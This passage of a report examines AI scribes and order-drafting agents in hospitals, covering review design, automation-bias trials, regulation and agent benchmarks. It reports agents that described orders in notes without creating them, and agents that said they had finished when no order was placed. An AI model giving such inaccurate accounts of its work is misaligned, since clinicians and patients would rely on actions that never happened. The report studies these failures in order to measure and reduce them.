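Many corrections restore something the draft left out. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 AI drafts with the final notes at a Melbourne hospital. Doctors made 872 additions and 271 deletions, and 83% of the additions were of information already in the transcript. Omissions are hard to notice because the remaining text still reads well. Felix Busch, a radiologist whom Arnett interviewed, gives the example of a summary that leaves out a lung nodule.

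The Melbourne team counted the changes doctors made but not the errors they missed. The UC Davis and Fox studies counted errors only in drafts, so none of these studies shows how many errors remain in signed notes, which is the figure a hospital most needs. Klang (2026) argues for measuring safety after signing, because people and software may copy, summarise or code an error from a signed note. A later AI summary could repeat the error and correctly cite the signed note as its source.

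### What helps a reviewer

Four design features could make errors easier to catch. None of the trials above tested any of them separately.

| Feature | How it could help | What it can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to the source | The reviewer can open the chart entry or transcript passage behind a statement | Omitted facts, which have no link | Duke's Scout trial tested a reading tool with links, but not the links alone |
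| Marked uncertainty | The reviewer sees which statements to check first | Errors the software does not flag | Design advice |
| Doses copied word for word | Conventional software inserts the dose, so the language model cannot alter it | A medication list that is already out of date | Design advice |
| Required edits or confirmation | The reviewer cannot accept a draft without taking an extra step | A trivial edit or a habitual click | Confirmation is official advice in Ontario; the simulation suggests that edits alone are a poor safeguard |

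The software should copy doses with particular care when the doctor changes one during the visit. If the medication list shows 500 mg and the doctor says 1,000 mg, the software should show both and have the doctor confirm which is right.

Automated checking has more direct evidence. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements in AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Such a checker could help with discharge summaries, but it would miss omissions because it checks only what the draft contains.

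Reviewers can look for omissions with the same kind of checklist used for chart summaries. A checklist for a discharge summary might include allergies, changed medicines, pending results and follow-up. The clinician could decide how urgent a patient message is before seeing the draft, since two of the four errors in the simulation were missed emergencies. A hospital can test either approach by planting errors in a training copy of the EHR and counting how many its staff catch.

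### Rules on disclosure and review

In England, clinicians don't need explicit consent to use an ambient scribe for a patient's own care, but they must tell the patient at the start of the session and respect an objection. NHS England's staff guidance also requires them to check every note and correct any errors before the text enters the record. It recommends ending a letter or summary with a line saying that an ambient scribe helped to write it and that someone in a named professional role has reviewed it. In the Wisconsin trial, patients were asked for consent, and only 22 (fewer than 0.1%) declined.

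Ontario's auditor general recommended that clinicians confirm they have reviewed AI-generated notes before finalising them, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026).

In October 2024, the United States had no federal approval process for AI tools that draft replies to patients. Micky Tripathi, then the health department's acting chief AI officer, explained that these tools did not meet the regulator's definition of a medical device, according to *Why MyChart's AI is unregulated* in Becker's Hospital Review. State rules on telling patients about AI can differ, so a US hospital has to check its own state's law.

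Under the MHRA's July 2026 guidance, whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended purpose. A scribe that only summarises conversations is normally exempt, but it becomes a medical device if its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A scribe is also a medical device if it suggests diagnoses, even with an on-screen disclaimer, or if it saves notes and places orders without review.

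In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that even a plain summary involves judgement about what matters. The college warns that if such tools fall outside device regulation, more of the responsibility for errors will fall on clinicians and hospitals. The MHRA's distinction is easier for a buyer to apply, but the evidence on omissions supports the college's point that summarising requires judgement.

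A product's status can also change when its maker adds a feature. Afshar and Baumann note that their health system could not control the scribe's updates and got no notice of sudden ones. In a 2026 letter to NHS leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, NHS England tells hospitals to secure contractual rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including updates to the AI model.

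## Preparing actions for a person to sign

At tier 3, a person's signature is one of the last checks before a pharmacy or laboratory acts on an order, so safety depends heavily on how well people review what the tool prepares.

### From a spoken plan to a pended order

Suppose the doctor in the diabetes visit says, "Let's go up to 1,000 milligrams of metformin twice a day." An ambient tool that listens to the visit can turn this sentence into a pended order in four steps.

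| Step | What the tool does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the intent | Finds an instruction to raise the metformin dose | Mishears the drug, or treats an option the doctor only mentioned as a decision |
| Match it to the catalogue | Picks one metformin product from the hospital's list of orders | Picks the extended-release tablet instead of the standard one |
| Fill in the details | Adds the dose, route, timing, quantity and pharmacy | Copies the old dose from the last prescription |
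| Queue the order | Saves it for the doctor to sign | Uses the wrong chart, or leaves the old 500 mg prescription active as well |

**Extracting the intent.** Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe errors they saw while using Epic's ambient tool at OLVG, a hospital in Amsterdam. The tool turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. When another patient told a cardiologist about their cancer history, it wrote "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in the draft. Both errors were in notes, but the tool can also suggest orders from the same recordings. An error like the chemotherapy one is more dangerous in an order because it turns something the patient reported into an instruction.

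*Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes a public test of this step run by Microsoft researchers. Six teams used language models to find 255 orders in 100 doctor-patient conversations, many of them staged. The best system scored 81.8% on a measure that falls with every missed or invented order. It did worse on the wording of the orders (66.8%) and much worse on the reasons for them (29.5%). Today's models would probably do better, since the winning team used GPT-4. The medically trained annotators didn't always agree on the right answer.

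In one sample conversation, the doctor asks for an A1c test in about a month and tells the patient to continue omeprazole. The correct answer includes the test but not omeprazole, because the doctor didn't renew the prescription. The answer format has no separate field for timing, and the correct answer lists the test only as "hemoglobin a1c", so a system could get full marks for an order that sends the patient to the laboratory a month early.

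According to Microsoft's help page *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic*, the scribe sends each suggested order to the EHR, which matches it to the available options. If a hospital hasn't set up this link, clinicians see the suggestion as text and use it to search for the right order. The same product can therefore be at tier 2 in one hospital and tier 3 in another. Microsoft calls the suggestions "memory aids" and tells users to speak clearly when they intend to place an order.

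Doctors rarely say everything an order needs, so Oracle's tool fills in the rest from the patient's earlier orders, the physician's saved favourites and the organisation's preferences. Pennic (2026), in *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features*, says it infers the likely dose, frequency and pharmacy. This saves typing, but past orders are a poor guide when the doctor wants to change something. If the doctor says only "increase the metformin", the past orders still show the old dose of 500 mg. A wrong dose is also harder to notice than "plant care" when the patient has taken that dose for years.

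### Oracle's and Epic's order tools

Oracle Health and Epic launched tools of this kind on February 2 and 4, 2026, according to Awesome Capital's *Opportunity and risk of embedded EHR AI* (2026), a repost of a trade article.

Oracle (2026) added automated order creation to its Clinical AI Agent in the United States. The agent listens to the appointment and drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging, new and repeat prescriptions, and follow-up visits, which the physician reviews and approves. In August, Oracle (2026) added suggested billing codes to the same screen for a clinician to confirm. As of November 2026, Oracle's product page listed drafting notes and orders among the agent's current functions, but described coordinating referrals and drafting prior authorisations as planned. Customers may not be using a feature that Oracle has launched. In April, for example, Southwest General already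 used the agent for notes but still only planned to add order creation, according to another Oracle press release.

Epic's AI Charting drafts the visit note and, according to Epic's launch statement, "queues up orders based on the conversation". TechTarget reported that seven organisations had implemented it at its release. By August, Epic was calling its ambient tool Chart with Art and had made it part of Ergo Visit, a redesigned screen for office visits. Four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana began using Ergo Visit on August 3, and five physicians elsewhere were also piloting it, according to *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026). Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Ochsner becomes 1st health system to use Epic’s Ergo Visit* that one of the Ochsner users, a physician assistant, said the tool had drafted medication orders during a visit after surgery.

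These descriptions place both products at tier 3. Oracle calls its drafted orders "highly accurate", but neither company's launch announcement gives an error rate. Isil Arican, who leads the AI scribe project at Stanford Health Care, said that ambient orders were not yet delivering consistent value there (Bruce, 2026, *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned*).

Orders have increased at Penn Medicine alongside its use of ambient AI, according to HealthTech's *Ambient AI Is Returning the ‘Joy Back to Medicine’* (2026). Anna Schoenbaum, Penn Medicine's chief digital applications officer, suggested that doctors may be having more thorough conversations with patients but said the cause was still unclear. Hospitals that introduce order suggestions should count orders before and after, since more orders mean more to review.

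### How many errors get through

Approval is a safety control, and like any other control it catches some share of errors. A hospital can estimate how many remain:

errors that get through = suggestions × error rate × share of errors missed

The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Small deployment | Large deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions a week | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Wrong suggestions (2%) | 20 | 100 |
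| Share caught | 60% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 12 | 40 |
| Errors that get through | 8 | 60 |

The number of suggestions rises fivefold, but the number of errors that get through rises seven and a half times because reviewers also catch a smaller share. To keep the larger deployment to eight missed errors a week, reviewers would have to catch 92% of all errors. If they still caught only 40%, the tool's error rate would have to fall from 2% to below 0.3%. Neither catch rate in the table is especially pessimistic, since physicians caught a smaller share of errors in the simulation of AI-drafted replies to patients.

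Each number in the formula has to be measured separately. The EHR can count suggestions. To find the error rate, someone has to compare a sample of suggestions, as they stood before review, with what the clinicians intended. To measure the catch rate, the hospital needs errors it already knows about, such as ones it has planted.

The share of suggestions that clinicians reject is a poor measure of the share of errors they catch. If they reject 12 suggestions out of 1,000, they may have caught 12 of 20 errors, or there may have been only 12 errors to catch. They may also have rejected some correct suggestions because the patient changed their mind.

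A single total also gives a wrong insulin dose the same weight as a duplicate blood test, so a hospital should do the calculation separately for each type of order. The formula leaves out orders that the doctor gave but the tool missed. Doctors who used to enter every order themselves may come to rely on the list and not notice that an order is missing.

### Evidence from drug alerts

Hospitals have long asked clinicians to respond to prompts while ordering drugs. EHRs warn prescribers about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions, and prescribers can usually override these warnings.

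At two Saudi hospitals, 5.1 million prescribed medications led to 4.4 million alerts, and clinicians overrode 95% of them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 323 alerts for every 100 medications ordered for inpatients. Clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of the overrides. In a sample of overrides, the researchers judged those of drug allergy alerts inappropriate most often. These alerts can warn of a life-threatening reaction.

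*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found a lower override rate in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Between 2009 and 2011, clinicians there accepted 40% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts. The practices had screened out unimportant alerts, which may explain part of the difference, although the two studies also covered different alerts, countries and periods. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. A high override rate can therefore reflect poor alerts rather than careless clinicians. But the inappropriate overrides, about a third of those reviewed, put patients at increased risk of problems such as heart damage and dangerously low blood pressure.

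These figures are indirect evidence about AI-prepared orders, since overriding a warning is different from signing a pended order. In both cases, though, the quickest click lets the order through. The figures also matter because a hospital may expect its existing alerts to stop an AI tool's mistakes. If the tool prepares a penicillin order for an allergic patient, an allergy alert will probably appear, but a clinician used to dismissing alerts may dismiss it too.

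### Experiments on over-reliance

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), so training alone was evidently not enough to protect against automation bias.

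Experience gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

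Wrong advice is especially persuasive when evidence seems to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

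The researchers then looked at cases in which the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. When physicians thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These groups are small, and the researchers didn't assign them at random, so harder questions may account for some of the gap.

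Errors in the Pakistani trial and the mammogram experiment were far more common than the 2% in the illustration. Frequent errors could put reviewers on their guard, so they might miss a larger share when errors are rare. In all three experiments, the AI suggested an answer, whereas an ambient order usually starts from a decision the clinician has already made and said aloud. A clinician who asked for metformin will probably notice an order for another drug. The experiments are more relevant to details the tool infers, such as tablet strength, and to orders it proposes on its own.

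The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In theory, hurried people have less attention and so rely more on automation. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, cites one experiment in which time pressure increased reliance and another in which it reduced it. There is also little direct evidence on volume, because these experiments did not compare light and heavy workloads. The fall from 60% to 40% in the illustration is therefore an assumption. A hospital can test it by measuring its own catch rate on quiet and busy days.

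There is clearer evidence that extra effort discourages people from correcting errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work. If an order screen requires one click to approve a dose and six to change it, some wrong doses will probably get through just because of the extra clicks.

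### Designing the approval screen

Several design choices could raise the catch rate, but most of the evidence for them comes from other tasks.

| Design choice | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Show the evidence with the order | People rely less on wrong output when they can check it easily | Evidence that only looks supportive makes errors more convincing |
| Do not preselect approval | Defaults strongly affect what clinicians order | Adds a click to every correct order |
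| Require a second signer for high-risk drugs | A second person may see what the first missed | Takes staff time, and each signer may rely on the other |
| Plant test cases | Measures the catch rate directly | A planted order could reach a real patient |
| Limit batch signing | Gives each order a moment of attention | Clinicians may click through the orders one by one just as fast |

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. Short, checkable facts are therefore more useful than a paragraph of reasoning. For the metformin order, the screen could show the doctor's words from the transcript, the current prescription and the latest kidney result with its date. It should also mark the details the tool inferred. If the doctor never stated a dose, the tool could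 leave that field blank so that the doctor has to choose a dose instead of checking one.

The same research suggests that people rely less on AI when they make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. This is hard to arrange for every order, but a hospital could do it when the tool proposes something nobody mentioned in the visit. The clinician might record whether the patient needs a change of treatment before seeing the prepared order.

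A warning about the tool's reliability may help too. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green signal for each case, based on ratings by three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the signal and the accuracy figure. How well AI models check orders needs separate testing.

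The hospital should find out whether its EHR preselects recommended suggestions and switch this off for drug orders, because changing a default had a large effect in the platelet study described earlier. Rejecting or editing an order should take no more clicks than approving it.

**A second signer.** If two signers each missed 40% of errors and their mistakes were independent, only 16% of errors would get past both. The eight errors a week in the smaller deployment would fall to about three. In practice, both may miss the same plausible dose, and the second may assume that the first has checked it. The second signer should therefore see the source information as well as the first signature. *What's coming in Epic*, in Becker's Hospital Review, listed virtual dual sign-off for high-risk medicines as a planned feature. The extra time is easier to justify for drugs such as insulin or chemotherapy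 than for a routine A1c test.

The safest place to test reviewers with planted errors is a training copy of the EHR, although staff who know they are being tested may check more carefully. In the live system, the server must block planted orders from reaching the pharmacy even if a clinician signs them, and the screen should reveal the error immediately afterwards. Small samples give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 69%.

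**Batch signing.** Meijer and de Jong write that specialists tend to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, a habit they found unsafe with AI drafts. A "sign all" button makes it easy to do the same with orders. A hospital could keep the button for routine laboratory tests but require a separate signature for every new drug or changed dose. The hospital could also track how long each order is open before someone signs it. Two seconds may be fine for a repeat A1c test, but a clinician who approves every new prescription that fast is unlikely to be reading them.

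### Where US device regulation starts to matter

A law that the US Congress passed in 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains how it interprets the exclusion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, which FDA (2026) issued on January 29, replaced one from January 6. The guidance is not binding. It says that a software function is outside the device definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

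1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

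One of the FDA's examples fits the diabetes visit. Software that reminds a clinician to order an A1c test, based on the patient's diagnosis, the date of the last test and practice guidelines, is not a device if it also meets the fourth criterion. Software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes to detect low blood sugar is a device. The FDA treats a single laboratory result as medical information but a stream of readings as a pattern.

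Pended orders may not meet the third criterion. The FDA says that software fails it by giving a specific treatment output or directive, and a pended order names one drug at one dose. However, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. If a patient needs a second diabetes drug and several would be suitable, a tool that lists them is more likely to meet the criterion than one that prepares an order for one of them.

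For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the inputs and explain in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data. In one example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails because the clinician can't tell which inputs it used, whether the training data resemble their own patients or which factors led to the recommendation. The FDA therefore classes it as a device, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases and the clinician has enough time to think.

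Software for time-critical decisions, such as an alarm for sepsis or stroke, also counts as a device. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act at once won't have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias increases under urgency. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. A hospital that wants order suggestions in its emergency department should expect to be asked whether the decisions they support are time-critical.

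A tool that only writes down a doctor's spoken order makes no recommendation of its own, so the four criteria matter less for it than for a tool that chooses a dose the doctor didn't mention or proposes an order nobody discussed. One product may do all three, so a hospital should ask the vendor which functions it considers outside device regulation and why.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software enables clinicians to do. A tool can meet it by displaying all the right information, even if the clinicians at a hospital sign every order without reading it, so the hospital still has to measure how often its clinicians catch errors.

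## Testing how reliably an agent acts

A doctor who signs each order can stop some of a tool's mistakes, but a tier 4 tool may complete a transaction without review. A hospital therefore first needs to know how often the tool acts correctly on its own. Researchers measure this by having agents work in test record systems, where a wrong order can't reach a patient.

### How a test record system works

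A typical test record system is a FHIR server loaded with de-identified patient records. The agent receives a task in plain language and a list of functions for searching the records and creating entries. It makes one call after another until it reports that it has finished or reaches a limit. A grading program then compares what the agent did with what it should have done.

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) includes a task that would fit the diabetes visit. The agent has to find the patient's last A1c result, compare its date with today's, and order one new test if the result is more than a year old or none if it isn't. The agent can go wrong in several ways, and a good test checks for each.

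| Check | How the A1c task can go wrong | How a test can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | The agent orders a different blood test, or repeats an A1c from three months ago | Compare the order with the correct one, and include cases that need no order |
| Right patient | The order goes into the chart of someone with a similar name | Compare the patient identifier in the order with the one in the task |
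| Right destination | The agent sends the order to a server address that rejects it | Look for the order in the record after the run |
| No extra action | The agent also renews the metformin | List every entry the run created, changed or deleted |
| Same result on repeat runs | The agent orders the test in four runs out of five | Run the task several times and compare the orders |

### MedAgentBench and its second version

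Two physicians wrote MedAgentBench's 300 tasks, which fall into ten categories. Half only require reading data, and the rest involve recording data or ordering tests, drugs or referrals. The server holds about 785,000 entries for 100 patients. The agent can call nine functions and has at most eight rounds to finish each task.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 completed the most tasks (69.67%) of the 12 models in the February 2025 results. It completed 85.33% of the reading tasks but only 54.00% of the action tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a lower overall score (62.00%) but the highest action score (71.33%). A hospital choosing a model for write access should therefore look at the action score rather than the overall score.

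MedAgentBench leaves out two of the five checks. Each agent gets one attempt per task, so the score doesn't measure whether it would do the same thing again. The agent's orders also never reach the record. The server takes about 90 seconds to start, so to avoid restarting it for every task, the test software checks only that an order is readable and then reports success to the agent. The grader works from the agent's request.

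*MedAgentBench v2*, by Chen, Postelnik and colleagues, reports that an agent using GPT-4.1 scored 91.0%. The original agent had to write its own web requests and often made syntax errors. The new one had a ready-made function for each kind of search and order, a calculator, a fixed format for answers and instructions to plan before acting. GPT-4.1 was not among the original 12 models, so the model may account for some of the gain. Still, the same model can evidently perform much better or worse depending on the software around it.

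A further change raised the score to 98.0%. When the agent failed a task, a model wrote a short correction, which was added to the agent's instructions. One correction was to treat a missing A1c result as more than a year old. The original task didn't specify what to do without a result, so the agent had learned the answer this grader accepted. A hospital could teach an agent its own conventions in the same way, but the 98% score is a poor predictor of how well the agent would do on unfamiliar work.

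The agent's score of 88.67% on 300 new tasks is a better guide, because the researcher who ran it had not seen those tasks beforehand. In one task, the agent had to stop all drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. It cancelled one order for ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, but missed another that named the drug only in free text. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues advise that agents only recommend starting or stopping a drug and leave the decision to a physician, as in tier 3.

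### Longer clinical tasks

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work closer to a physician's. Its 100 tasks come from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question about a patient. The agent must find the relevant results, decide what to do, create the orders and write the note, which takes an average of 27 calls. This server does save the agent's changes to the record, and grading scripts then check it for the orders. AI judges grade much of the reasoning and the notes.

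Each task has about seven checkpoints, and the agent completes the task only if it passes all of them. Liu and colleagues ran every task three times. In the table, pass@1 is the share of tasks an agent completes in one attempt and pass^3 is the share it completes in all three. The results are from May 2026.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18% |
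| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6% |

These were the best three of the 12 models and the best open one. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed, they were more often on the right track but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning than they were outright wrong. When an action failed, the agent had usually described the order in its note but never created it. In a real clinic, the next person to read that note would believe that the patient had been referred.

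In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 mistook a patient's secondary adrenal insufficiency for the primary form and recommended fludrocortisone, which she didn't need and which can raise blood pressure. It also included an urgent cardiology referral in its plan but never ordered it.

PhysicianBench says little about wrong-patient errors, because each task runs on its own server, loaded with that task's patient record.

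### Administrative work

A hospital can most easily justify tier 4 for administrative jobs, but these aren't necessarily easier for agents. *χ-Bench* (also written CHI-Bench; Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) sets 75 tasks in a simulator of 20 healthcare applications. The tasks cover three jobs: requesting prior authorisation for a provider, reviewing such requests for an insurer, and managing a patient's care as a nurse. Some include a conversation with a simulated patient or reviewer. The agent has 87 tools and a handbook of 1,290 documents, and can't undo a step after submitting it.

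The best of 30 combinations of model and agent software was Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It completed 28.0% of tasks (95% confidence interval about 20% to 37%), and its pass^3, the rate of succeeding in all three attempts at a task, was 18.7%. When agents worked through all the tasks in a single session, the success rate fell to 3.8%. A hospital should therefore start a new session for each case.

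### MIRA and simulated emergency patients

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) tested an agent called MIRA on 574 real emergency cases spanning eight diagnoses. A second AI played the patient, answering from the documented history. MIRA asked questions, ordered tests, made a diagnosis, prescribed drugs and arranged admission in a simulated EHR.

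Physicians worked through 311 of the cases in the same simulator. MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of them correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians and 71.1% for a group of four residents and two board-certified physicians.

Its prescriptions are more relevant to write access. A physician reviewed 468 of them, for 56 patients, and found no severe drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsuitable for the patient's kidneys. But 11 prescriptions had the wrong dose and 15 had the wrong route, such as a tablet instead of an injection. Someone would have had to catch each of these errors before the patient received the drug.

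The journal's *Peer Review File* shows how much the grading can affect such comparisons. In the first version of the paper, MIRA matched 94.6% of patients' existing medicines, while physicians matched only 5.1%. The agent had instructions to list every drug, whereas physicians could write "Continue home meds", which the grader counted as no match. One reviewer also objected that the AI judges belonged to the same model family as the agent and might favour its style.

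The published paper answers some of these objections by adding the comparison with four board-certified physicians and the physician's review of prescriptions. The cases are still simpler than much emergency work, since every patient had one of eight known diagnoses. A reviewer noted that the simulator returned "N/A" for any requested test that the original doctors hadn't done. An unusual but useful test could therefore never help.

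### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | Date of results | Typical task | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | February 2025 | Look up a value or place one order | Correct answer or request | 69.67%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 |
| MedAgentBench v2 | Presented in 2026 | The same 300 tasks | The same | 91.0%, GPT-4.1 (98.0% with corrections) |
| PhysicianBench | May 2026 | A specialist's consultation, with orders and a note | Every checkpoint passed | 46.3%, GPT-5.5 |
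| χ-Bench | 2026 | An administrative case from start to finish | Every fixed check passed, plus an AI judge's approval | 28.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| MIRA | June 2026 | An emergency case | Correct diagnosis | 87.8% in the comparison with physicians |

Much of the difference between GPT-4.1's 91% on single orders and GPT-5.5's 46% on whole consultations comes from the length of the tasks and the all-or-nothing scoring. Better models don't explain it, because GPT-4.1 is the older model. PhysicianBench tasks average 6.7 checkpoints, so an agent that passes each checkpoint 89% of the time would pass all of them in about 46% of tasks (0.89^6.7). This is only an illustration, since one early mistake often causes several later ones, but it shows that the two scores could come from agents of similar skill.

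MIRA's figure measures something else again. A case counted as correct if the diagnosis was right, even if a prescription had the wrong dose.

Clear instructions also raise scores. MedAgentBench supplies the code for the test, the threshold and the dosing rule, which a busy doctor would leave out. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) built 324 four-part conversations in which the doctor's requests become vaguer, down to phrases like "given all this", and found that leading models handled them unreliably. They also cite earlier research in which performance fell by an average of 39% when researchers spread a request over several messages instead of stating it fully at the start.

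The models in the PhysicianBench table came out no later than April 2026, and newer models have since replaced them, so current agents may score higher than GPT-5.5's 46%. A hospital considering a current model should look for its score on these tests or run them itself, since PhysicianBench, χ-Bench and both versions of MedAgentBench are public.

### The arithmetic of repeat runs

If GPT-5.5 had the same 46.3% chance on every PhysicianBench task, and its attempts were independent, it would complete a task three times in a row with this probability:

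0.463 × 0.463 × 0.463 ≈ 0.10

The agent actually completed 28% of tasks in all three runs. The next table compares the pattern expected if every task had an equal chance of success with the pattern that the published rates imply. Liu and colleagues don't list the counts for the second pattern, so the table uses the whole numbers that fit the published rates. This assumes that the paper's third rate, for at least one success in three attempts, was calculated from each task's observed success rate.

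| Successful runs out of three | Expected with equal chances | Implied by the results |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 tasks | 28 tasks |
| 2 | 35 tasks | 21 tasks |
| 1 | 40 tasks | 13 tasks |
| 0 | 15 tasks | 38 tasks |

GPT-5.5 never failed on the 28 tasks in the top row, but it succeeded in only about a quarter of its attempts on the other 72. Its 46% average would rule out write access for the whole set, even though some of the tasks might qualify on their own. This favours granting write access for one narrow type of task at a time.

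The results for the best agent in χ-Bench show when this approach works. Each of the three jobs has 25 tasks.

| Job | pass@1 | pass^3 expected with equal chances | pass^3 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing requests for an insurer | 41.3% | 7% | 40.0% |
| Requesting prior authorisation | 18.7% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Managing a patient's care | 24.0% | 1.4% | 4.0% |

In the insurer's reviews, the agent completed 10 tasks every time, one task once and the other 14 never. If a hospital can work out what the 10 have in common, it can limit the agent to similar cases. In care management, the agent completed 12 tasks at least once but only one every time. Limiting it by task type would not help much there, because the agent sometimes failed at the same tasks it completed on other attempts.

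However, three successes are weak evidence of reliability. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task will pass all three runs about half the time, so GPT-5.5 probably passed some of its 28 tasks by luck. The tasks are also individual patients' cases, whereas a hospital has to approve a type of action. Broad types are little help, since GPT-5.5's success rate ranged only from 40.7% for treatment planning to 54.9% for investigating a problem and assessing risk. A type such as "order an A1c if the last one is more than a year old" is narrow enough to test.

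The hospital then needs enough different cases of that type, because repeating one case would only show that the agent can handle that case. If the agent handles 59 cases without an error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%. To be equally confident that it is below 1%, the hospital needs 299 cases without an error. Both figures hold only if the test cases resemble the live ones.

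### Different orders from identical inputs

A pass or fail score can also stay the same while the agent's orders change. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, September 2026) reported on 1,000 runs of MedAgentBench. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, each ran 50 tasks five times with identical inputs at each of two temperature settings. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

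Llama varied most at the higher temperature. It placed at least one order in 43 of the 50 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43.

| What differed between identical runs | Tasks (of 43) |
|---|---|
| The order was missing from at least one run | 26 |
| The orders had a different code, recorded value, drug or dose | 28 |
| The orders went to different server addresses | 12 |

In 22 of these tasks, the benchmark marked every run as a fail, even though the agent acted differently between runs. Most of the missing orders would have been hard to notice, because 61 of the 72 runs without an order in the 26 tasks ended normally, with the agent reporting that it had finished.

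The address also affected whether an order was created. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent an identical order to two addresses on the benchmark's own server, and one created the order while the other rejected it. During the test, though, the agent received a success message for both. An agent that receives no rejection has no reason to try again, and it may tell the doctor that the order is in place.

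A lower temperature reduced the variation but didn't remove it. Llama's orders still differed in 11 of the 21 tasks in which it placed any, and Qwen's in 3 of 20. At temperature zero, both models gave identical text when they handled one request at a time, but the text varied in 4 of 12 tests when the server was also handling other requests. A hospital's server will usually handle many requests at once, so setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same order every time.

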